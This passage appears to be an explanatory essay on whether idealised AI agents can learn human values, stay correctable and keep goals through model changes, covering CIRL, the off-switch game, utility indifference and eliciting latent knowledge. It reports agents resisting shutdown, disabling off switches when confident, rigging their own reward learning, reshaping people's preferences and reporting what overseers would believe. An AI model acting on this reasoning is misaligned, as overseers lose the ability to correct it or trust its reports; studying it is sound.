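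In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

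In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). She is teaching the robot, although nobody told her to teach. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones chosen only to earn the most reward.

The three explanations of the button press don't arise here, because CIRL settles the question of the planner by assumption. The human knows her own reward function, it never changes, and the robot knows how she turns it into actions. The two also start from the same prior and agree on their plan before she learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players in this way "clearly infeasible in reality". In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik,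 Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) relax the assumption that the human is rational and apply the method to larger problems. (The off-switch game, about whether a robot lets a person turn it off, is a special case of CIRL.)

*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that such methods work only if people are perfectly rational or designers can specify exactly how they depart from rationality. This may be too strict, since under the more hopeful result from Hong and colleagues, an approximate model of people would be enough to infer approximately correct values. Either way, the robot needs a model of people, however intelligent it is.

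### An agent that steers its own learning

An agent may also have to act on its goal while it is still learning what that goal is. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can give the agent a reason to learn the wrong goal. In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". It can score 10 with the banker's goal but only 1 with the doctor's, so it has a reason to ask the mother.

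A child that maximises whatever goal it ends up with asks the mother, even if asking her lowers its score by 1 point under either goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn.

They also trained agents on a small grid where each step costs 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent avoids them both, so its goal remains an even mixture of banker and doctor, and it goes straight to the banker's money. It scores 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the doctor's goal, where asking the father first would have earned it 0.7. The agent knows what its parents would say, but it avoids asking because the designers told it to maximise a quantity that it can raise by not asking. Better reasoning would only help it do so.

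Learning works differently if the agent treats the right career as a fixed fact about the world. Write *R* for one possible reward function, *a* for an action and *o* for the answer that follows. If the action can't affect which reward function is correct, then for every action,

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,P(R \mid a, o) = P(R)$$

The average of the agent's possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely the agent considers each one, equals its present belief. So the agent can't choose a question that it expects to push its beliefs towards the easier career.

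Suppose each career is equally likely to be right, the father knows which one is, and the mother says "banker" regardless. Her answer has a likelihood of 1 in both cases, so it leaves the probability that banking is right at 1/2 and is worth nothing to the agent. Without the father's answer, the agent's best choice is banking, with an expected score of 0.5 × 10 = 5. His answer raises the expected score to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the agent would give up as much as half a point to ask him.

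Keeping this average constant isn't enough to prevent manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play at chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two possible goals, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. White winning and Black winning each still have a probability of 1/2 of being the goal, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To rule this out, the reward function must depend only on facts that the agent can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*.

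Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. If they tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the function itself. If they instead specify the function that person *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, the agent learns nothing about the answer by tampering with the envelope.

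This protection requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An AI can also change what people want. A Bayesian agent with an accurate model of advertising would discount purchases caused by its own manipulative adverts as evidence of what people want. But if its designers define a person's values as whatever she will want next year, changing her tastes becomes a legitimate way to score well. The designers have to decide whether to count her present values, her future values or the values she would have had without the AI, and they can't settle this by observing her behaviour.

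### How much must ideal agents tell each other?

CIRL also assumes that the human and the robot share a prior, as the computer scientist Aran Nayebi points out. Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) analyzes how long even honest, fully rational agents with unlimited computation would take to agree without that assumption. In the model, *N* agents exchange messages about *M* objectives, each of which scores every possible state of a task. The agents agree when, with probability greater than 1 − δ, their estimates of each objective's expected score differ by at most ε.

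Two agents with one objective can always agree after a number of messages of the order

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where *D* is the number of possible states. If they start with the same prior, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson removes *D* altogether and needs only about 1/(δε²) messages. The difference can be enormous. A task with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states, so a method that needs a message for each one is hopeless.

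Nayebi (2026) adds in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that, whatever method the agents use, in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits. He concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set of values instead.

This formula alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. For two agents, a million objectives and ε = 0.01, it gives about 27 million bits (just over 3 megabytes), times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The number of bits becomes impractical only if the number of objectives or agents is astronomical. Nayebi also proves a minimum that grows with *D*, but only for a particular class of methods and for agents whose priors differ.

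Computation matters much more for bounded agents. In one of Nayebi's examples, two bounded agents have a common prior, a single objective and very loose standards of agreement, but the number of steps within which his method is guaranteed to finish has about 19 trillion digits. This is only an upper bound for his method, so faster methods may exist. Making the AI ideal would remove its share of the computation but not the human's.

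Agents can also agree in this sense without being aligned. The two button agents with opposite payoffs could assign the same probability to success and still want opposite things. Nayebi's bounds measure how much honest parties must communicate to estimate the same objectives, which is separate from the work of finding out what those objectives should be.

### When the person has no settled answer

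If the woman at the button were herself an ideal Bayesian agent, and the AI knew this, the AI would be uncertain only about her payoffs, and her choices would reveal them. Value learning is therefore hard for an ideal AI mainly because humans make mistakes that it can't identify without further assumptions, and because they may not have a definite set of values.

Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence of this. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can affect what people report about their own values. An AI that asked the same person on two days might therefore get two different accounts of which of her choices were mistakes, with no evidence that either was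 true.

Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. If we ask what the human brain is optimising, he thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't the answer people were looking for. A commenter on his essay suggests that when a person's preference is unclear, an AI should protect her ability to choose for herself, even if this sometimes satisfies her preferences less well. That may be a sensible rule, but it is another normative assumption that the designers would have to supply.

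## Would an ideal agent let people correct it?

The button agent with the mistyped payoff refuses correction because it judges the correction by that payoff. By contrast, an agent that learns values is trying to do what a person wants, and she knows what that is better than the agent does. If she tries to stop it, her decision is evidence about what she wants.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a simple model. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to a human. It can act without asking her, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer, which means proposing the action and letting her allow it or switch the robot off. As in CIRL, the robot aims to maximise her utility.

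Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot defers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot, deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure which. For example, if a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and no action 0, and the robot is 99% sure the action is good, then acting has an expected value of 9.8 and deferring 9.9, because the human would block a bad action.

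The result holds only if her decision carries information. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem, which says that free information never lowers expected utility. Write *E* for a piece of evidence the agent might receive, *a* for an action and *u*(*a*) for its utility. Then

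$$\sum_{E} P(E)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

The left side is the value of seeing the evidence before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the evidence can still do what it would have done without it. The theorem assumes that learning has no downside of its own and doesn't change the agent's options or utilities. It also assumes the agent is certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action.

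### Listening is not the same as obeying

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might still refuse to defer. The first is that the agent might not value learning. Good's theorem can fail for agents that give extra weight to the worst case, lack precise probabilities, or doubt that they will update correctly. Such doubt is reasonable for real machines, since exact updating is often too hard to compute and hardware can break. The first reason doesn't apply to an ideal Bayesian agent that knows it is one.

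Neth's other reason does apply to an ideal agent: people can send misleading signals. They may mishear a question, lie, or deceive themselves about what they want. Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times (1-e) \times 10 \;-\; 0.4 \times e \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

Acting at once is still worth 2, so the robot stops deferring once *e* exceeds 0.4. At *e* = 0.45, deferring is worth only 1.5. The robot would still give the action a 55% chance of being good if she rejected it.

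This doesn't contradict Good's theorem. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 2, the same as acting at once, because the robot would go ahead whatever she said. Deferring is worth less because it removes the option of acting after she says "no".

A much smaller error rate can be enough. In Neth's example, an assistant is considering booking a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, while asking the user first is worth 40.5 if her answer is perfectly reliable. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

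With payoffs of +10 and −10, a robot that thinks the action is good with probability *p* expects 20*p* − 10 from acting and 10*p* − 10*e* from deferring, where *e* is the probability that the human errs. If the robot leans towards acting, it therefore defers only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. For a human who errs 5% of the time, the values are as follows.

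| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | Defers |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | Defers |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |

Better reasoning can therefore make this problem worse. An agent that learns more from its evidence will usually become more confident, while the human's error rate stays the same, so the agent has less reason to accept the human's corrections.

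An agent is sometimes right to ignore a person's attempt to correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off on the way to preschool. Neth accepts that ignoring people can be rational but points out that it is only as sensible as the agent's prior. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

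Designers could make the agent less confident than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### When a request to stop is strong evidence

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must sacrifice something else they value to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this overlooks what an agent learns when someone asks it to stop. The request may be a sign of catastrophe, and even a small chance of catastrophe can be enough reason to stop when the agent is very confident that it should continue.

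Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 otherwise, so the expected value of acting at once is about 9. People ask the agent to stop in 90% of the cases where the action would be catastrophic and in 1% of the others. A request raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 8%, and the expected value of acting falls to about −73. The agent therefore stops, although it still thinks the action is probably fine.

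This is a good reply for agents that care about what people want. Thorstad says that anyone who expects advanced agents to be indifferent to people's wishes needs to argue for that assumption. But the reply doesn't help with an agent whose fixed goal leaves those wishes out, such as the button agent with the mistyped payoff.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game assumes that the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If the human errs 5% of the time and the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, deferring to her is worth 5.5. If the robot could discover the action's true value by studying her past choices, that would be worth 6, minus any losses from disabling the switch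 and studying her. The robot would disable the switch if those losses totaled less than 0.5.

Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI considers three possible goals equally likely to be the right one and believes that people know which it is. It could pursue a compromise between the three, which would score 4 out of 10. It could shut down and let people pursue the right goal themselves, which would score 6. Or it could stay on, watch people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue it more skilfully than they can, which would score 9. By then it would have nothing left to learn from them and no reason to defer. An ideal agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned the goal.

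The outcome could still be good if the AI learned the right goal. Yudkowsky worries that nobody knows how to write a prior that would reliably lead it there. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour people prefer, so asking them would never lead it to doubt the paperclips.

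Making the AI believe that it can never find out which goal is right would not solve the problem, because it defers only if it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn from their behaviour. If no observation could help, it would maximise the average of the possible goals, which amounts to having a fixed goal. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI would have to expect its own conclusions to be wrong even after taking that expectation into account. It is hard to see how an ideal Bayesian agent could do this, because any evidence that its conclusion was wrong would already have changed the conclusion.

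### Mistakes the agent cannot suspect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes small games in which a value learner resists correction because of a programming error. In one, an unknown number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 to the human if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. The AI tries to infer θ from the human's instructions, but there is a 10% chance that its programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. With this error, the AI believes the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1.

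The faulty AI therefore expects the risky action to be worth at least 2 whatever θ is. Under its formula, shutting down is never the best choice, so it has to treat an order to shut down as one of the random slips it expects people to make. In the 5% of games where the AI is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, and no outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so her expected payoff is negative.

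Designers could hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders. The human can then tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys. This policy is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty AI can bypass the point where she can shut it down, it will, and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because even an AI with the correct formula would shut down instead of doing anything useful.

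More computing power would not fix the faulty AI, because it lacks realizability: the true formula is not among its hypotheses. Testing its predictions might not reveal the fault. Carey describes an AI that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly but always performs the bad action, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

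Carey concludes that an off switch should still work when the rest of the design contains serious mistakes. The code that responds to the switch should be small enough for engineers to verify, and the agent should have no incentive to remove that code.

### Making the agent indifferent

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already tried to meet that last requirement without relying on uncertainty about the goal. They want an agent to shut down when people use the switch, and it should not try to prevent or cause the switch's use. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown orders. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

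A plain reward for shutting down is hard to set. If it is too low, the agent tries to protect itself from the switch. If it is too high, the agent may do something alarming so that people use the switch. *Utility indifference*, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward so that the two cases are worth the same. Let *U*<sub>N</sub> be the normal utility function and *U*<sub>S</sub> one that rewards shutting down properly. If nobody uses the switch, the agent receives *U*<sub>N</sub>. If somebody does, it receives *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*), where *a* is the action it took beforehand and

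$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{switch unused},\, a] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{switch used},\, a]$$

An agent that expects 20 from carrying on and 5 from shutting down thus receives an extra 15 if people stop it. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will shut down when told to and won't accept any loss to its normal goal just to change the chance of being stopped. The result doesn't require people to judge well or the normal goal to be correct, but designers must define safe shutdown in *U*<sub>S</sub>.

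The agent plans as if nobody will ever use the switch. It therefore won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to make sure that machines it builds obey shutdown orders. It can also have an incentive to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the toss has an expected value of 5. It could instead build a small arm that uses the off switch whenever the coin lands tails. The switch then stays unused only after heads, so the agent plans as if heads were certain and values the plan at 10. Better reasoning would help it find more plans like this.

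In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes a different way to remove the incentive to resist. Suppose an agent can take a direct route to its target, on which it may receive a shutdown request, or first make a detour to block such requests. The direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 6 if it accepts them, and the detour is worth 9. Hudson's new goal gives each route the value it would have if the agent refused requests, plus a small bonus, say 1, if the agent accepts them. If the agent accepts requests, the direct route scores 11 and the detour scores 10, so it takes the direct route and accepts requests. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal without reducing performance. The result holds only if the agent cares about nothing but the score for its present action, and if blocking requests in any other way would leave it at least slightly worse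 off.

### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five objectives in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, so it can still be an ideal expected-utility maximiser. The weights are far enough apart that giving up a safety objective for the task never increases the sum.

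For example, let the weights be 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1, with task utility between −10 and 10. Acting without approval lowers the first objective from +1 to −1, which reduces the weighted total by 200. The agent could gain at most 120 from truthfulness, 50 from avoiding irreversible effects and 20 from the task. It could gain nothing from the off-switch objective, because waiting already leaves the switch usable. The possible gains add up to 190, which is less than 200, so the agent waits. In the earlier table, the robot that was 99% sure gained 0.4 by ignoring the human, which is too little to outweigh a loss of 200.

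Nayebi proves that this works exactly for a single decision, no matter what the agent and the human know or how irrational the human is. The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds, and its stated conditions can hold only if each round counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before. If the objectives or the planning have errors, the bound on the chance of a violation grows more than ninefold with each added round. An ideal agent makes no planning errors, but it would still exploit any flaw in how designers had defined "approval" or "truth".

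The agent's obedience also doesn't guarantee that people benefit. With these weights, it would wait for approval even from the toddler in the car. Nayebi proves that an obedient agent can do harm and that a beneficial one can disobey. To show that his own agent benefits people, he assumes that the human switches it off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutting down.

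## What happens to an ideal agent's goal when its model of the world changes?

An agent can value something in the world, such as human approval or a diamond behind a camera, only if its goal refers to that thing. Designers have to describe the thing using some model of the world, and the model may turn out to be wrong. An agent's *ontology* is the set of basic things in its model, such as atoms or people. An ontology shift changes these basic things and can leave the agent's goal without a clear meaning.

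### A goal about carbon atoms

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) sets the deliberately simple task of describing a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it had unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because, unlike human happiness, it has a precise definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky thinks it would be hard to make the goal refer to diamonds even in an easier version of the task, where the agent is also separate from its world and nothing it meets predicts its choices.

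*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains the difficulty using an agent built to make diamonds. Its programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. The agent's model lists every atom with its bonds and a type number, which is 6 for carbon. The utility function counts type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The agent then runs experiments and adopts a better model, built from quantum fields. The new model contains no list of atoms, so the utility function counts zero diamonds whatever the agent does.

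A person would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and some electrons, and go on making diamonds. The article calls this step *utility rebinding* and describes finding a formula for it as an open problem. A bounded agent would probably need such a formula long before it discovered new physics. It can't model an aeroplane atom by atom, so it has to use several levels of description, and it may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds while its model of physics stays the same.

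### Translating the goal

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes translating each state of the agent's new model into the old one and scoring the translation with the original goal. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

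Let φ(*s′* | *s*) be the probability that state *s* of the new model corresponds to state *s′* of the old one. The new utility function is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second translation in the opposite direction. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of a step there, and translate the result back, the answer should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold when we start from the old model, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc's program starts with random translations and keeps adjusting them to reduce the total mismatch.

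The best of ten runs matched each end of the corridor with the same end in the old model and split the middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The table shows the values this translation gives for de Blanc's goal and for another goal.

| Goal in the old corridor | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
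| Stand second from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. It also takes too much computation for large models, and the search can return a translation that isn't the best.

Unlimited computation would fix the last two faults, but it wouldn't settle what the goal meant. In the old corridor, "stand at the right end" and "stand three steps from the left end" are the same goal, but in the new corridor they refer to different places. De Blanc's method gives the right end a value of 1 and its neighbour 0, although he concedes that the neighbour is a barely plausible answer. The method matches states that behave alike, and we can't tell from how a corridor behaves why anybody wanted the agent to stand there.

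### An agent that starts with every hypothesis

An ideal Bayesian agent doesn't go through an ontology shift, as the diamond agent did when it adopted a model it had never considered. If the ideal agent's prior covers all computable worlds, it already includes worlds with quantum physics, and experiments only move probability towards them from worlds made of classical atoms.

The designers still have to settle what counts as diamond in each of those worlds. The expected utility of an action *a* is

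$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \sum_{h} P(h)\; \mathbb{E}[U_h \mid a, h]$$

where *h* is a hypothesis and *U*<sub>h</sub> is the utility function as it applies to the world that *h* describes. If any *U*<sub>h</sub> is missing, the sum has no value. The agent needs this sum to choose its very first action, so the designers have to supply every *U*<sub>h</sub> before they switch it on. De Blanc expects them to do this in practice by writing a utility function for one model they understand and using an automatic translation to extend it to all the others.

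Giving the unfamiliar worlds a fixed utility is a poor way to fill the gap, because the agent then ignores how its actions affect those worlds. Suppose designers define diamond only for classical worlds and give every quantum world a utility of 0. After some experiments, the agent assigns classical worlds a total probability of one in a million. It can choose between a plan that makes a million tonnes of diamond only if the world is quantum and a plan that makes a single gram only if the world is classical. The first plan has an expected value of 0 and the second has an expected value of a millionth of a gram, so the agent chooses the second. Arbital points out that an agent that cares only about classical worlds behaves exactly like one that believes only in classical worlds.

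An agent that believed only in classical worlds could still predict quantum experiments. Its simplest explanation would be that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation. Realizability fails for this agent, but the agent may never discover this from its predictions, because its false hypothesis predicts the right observations.

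### Goals about observations and goals about the world

AIXI avoids this question because its reward is one of its inputs. Every program in its prior outputs observations and rewards in the same format, so AIXI can score the output without knowing what kind of world the program describes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate its reward signal instead of changing the world as its designers want. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to see diamonds could manipulate its observations instead of producing diamonds.

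An agent that values diamonds themselves has to value what happens inside each program. For a given history, AIXI adds up the weights of all the programs that print it and multiplies the total by the history's reward. If utility depends on the environment too, each program needs its own score:

$$u(\text{history}) \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, u(q, \text{history})$$

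Both sums run over the programs *q* that print the history. Suppose there are two such programs. In one, a diamond sits in a vault. In the other, a thief has taken it and left a fake that looks the same to every sensor. If the first program has three times the weight of the second, the agent gives the theft a probability of 1/4. A lock that would have stopped the thief is worth up to a quarter of a diamond to an agent that values the diamond, but nothing to an agent that values only its observations.

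As long as both programs predict the same observations, evidence can't change their relative weights, which come entirely from the prior. The designers therefore need a prior that treats such pairs sensibly and a rule for finding the diamond in each program. AIXI's formula assigns meaning only to a program's output. One program might store the position of every particle and another might use a format nobody would recognise, and there is no general rule for reading the amount of diamond from either.

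Wyeth and Hutter widen the class of goals that an agent like AIXI can have, but they don't supply this rule. Their proof that an optimal policy exists requires utility to be *continuous*, which roughly means that events in the distant future make little difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In one example, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the step at which it first takes a certain action. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

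Wyeth and Hutter also show that a choice can depend on how designers interpret a hypothesis. Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses eventually stop printing, which researchers often treat as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and suggest that the program may just have no more predictions. In the earlier example of a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2, treating silence as death made always gambling worth 2/3 and always playing safe worth 1. Suppose instead that the agent treats silence as ignorance and assumes the worst rewards that could follow. If every reward must be either 1 or 2, the gambler gets at least 1 per step, worth 1 in total, and the extra reward while the predictions last adds 1/3. Gambling is then worth 4/3, so the ranking reverses even though the programs' output is the same.

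These utility functions still depend only on the agent's actions and observations. Designers could in principle score each history by the average amount of diamond across the programs that fit it, but they would first need to know how to count the diamonds in each program.

Arbital's article suggests limiting the prior to hypotheses in a more readable language. A *Bayes net*, for instance, represents the world as variables and the dependencies between them. A goal could then refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This might fail if the most natural net for predicting the world simulates some other program, since the diamonds would again be hidden inside that program. The agent also cannot ask its programmers what they meant unless it can find them in its model, and a goal that identifies them by their carbon atoms has the same problem as the original goal.

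### What a person's values refer to

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, finds a similar difficulty in learning goals from people. In *The Pointers Problem*, he replaces the human with an ideal Bayesian agent, so the difficulty can't come from human mistakes. The agent's utility depends mostly on *latent variables*, things it infers but can't observe directly, such as other people's happiness. It wants people to be happy, not just to seem happy. It may also care about people it will never meet or affect, and none of its choices would reveal this.

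Suppose a person values the happiness of ghosts, and there are no ghosts. An AI that adopts her model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model will contain no ghosts, so part of her utility function will have nothing to apply to. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in the AI's model, correspond to the latent variables in her model, if any do. Wentworth expects that many do. For example, examining one tree gives information about other trees, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that pattern.

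An AI might try to avoid the problem of a changing world model by having a person rank pictures of possible futures. But she might miss a mass killing that the pictures don't show, so the AI could learn to keep mass killings out of the news.

A commenter on the essay offers a better solution if the person is an ideal agent: the AI should adopt her prior as well as her utility function. If the AI became convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese and she had no reason to agree, she wouldn't want it to act on that belief. If she would accept the AI's evidence, an AI that reasons from her prior would accept it too. Her utility function already applies to every hypothesis in her prior, so the AI doesn't need to translate it.

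This seems right, but it helps only if she has already assigned values to the worlds that an ideal AI would consider, which the diamond agent's designers did not do. Real people have never done this for most of those worlds. The commenter suggests that an AI could learn how people think they should revise their concepts, since people have often found that something they valued doesn't exist. That would give an AI some guidance about ghosts, provided people have settled views on such revisions.

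### Asking a predictor what it knows

Perhaps nobody needs to write a definition of diamond. A commenter on Arbital's article argues that the example tempts people to specify the goal by hand, an approach that won't work. An agent has to learn from its perceptions what a word such as "programmer" refers to, and it could use the same method to work out what the word refers to under a new theory of physics.

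*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how learning from examples could go wrong. In its scenario, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose video looks best. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

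Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has one for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad. They compare two reporters:

- The **direct translator** works out the human's variables from the predictor's. It finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
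- The **human simulator** works out what a human would believe after seeing the video, and gives that as its answer.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a simple kind of translation between two descriptions that would be enough for this question. Each feature of one description is a weighted sum of features of the other. For example, the probability that the diamond is in the vault is the sum of the probabilities that it is at each point inside.

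The developers can train the reporter only on cases that people understand. Both reporters answer all of these correctly, so even a thousand examples leave their relative weights unchanged under Bayes' theorem. When the thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the training data includes even one case where the camera fooled the people who wrote the answers, the evidence favours the human simulator.

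A better predictor doesn't solve this, because the predictor already represents the theft. An ideal learner would also need a prior that favours translation over simulation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes an attempt to separate the two by rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. If two worlds produce identical videos, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, the human simulator has to give the same answers for both. But a reporter might also pass this test by letting an irrelevant hidden fact, such as the colour of the thief's shoes, affect its answers.

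Even if the developers and the AI agree on the variables, training may not produce an honest agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) assumes this agreement, which sets the translation problem aside, and proves that a training strategy indifferent between robustly capable agents can't guarantee an honest agent, even when every evaluation during training is correct.

### Would two ideal reasoners share concepts?

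*Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that a translation exists, because the human's model and the AI's model both reflect the same reality. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one reasoner can count on this. Two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

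- **Mediation:** for an agent that knows Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

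The button from earlier, which succeeds with probability 0.8 or 0.4, is an example. Let *X*₁ be the results of a hundred presses and *X*₂ the results of another hundred. Alice's latent variable is the success rate. Given the rate, one batch gives no information about the other, and either batch alone would mislead her about the rate less than one time in 10,000. Bob's latent variable is which of five kinds of spring is inside the button. Three kinds give a rate of 0.8 and two give 0.4. Alice's rate is a function of Bob's spring, but she can't work out the spring from the rate.

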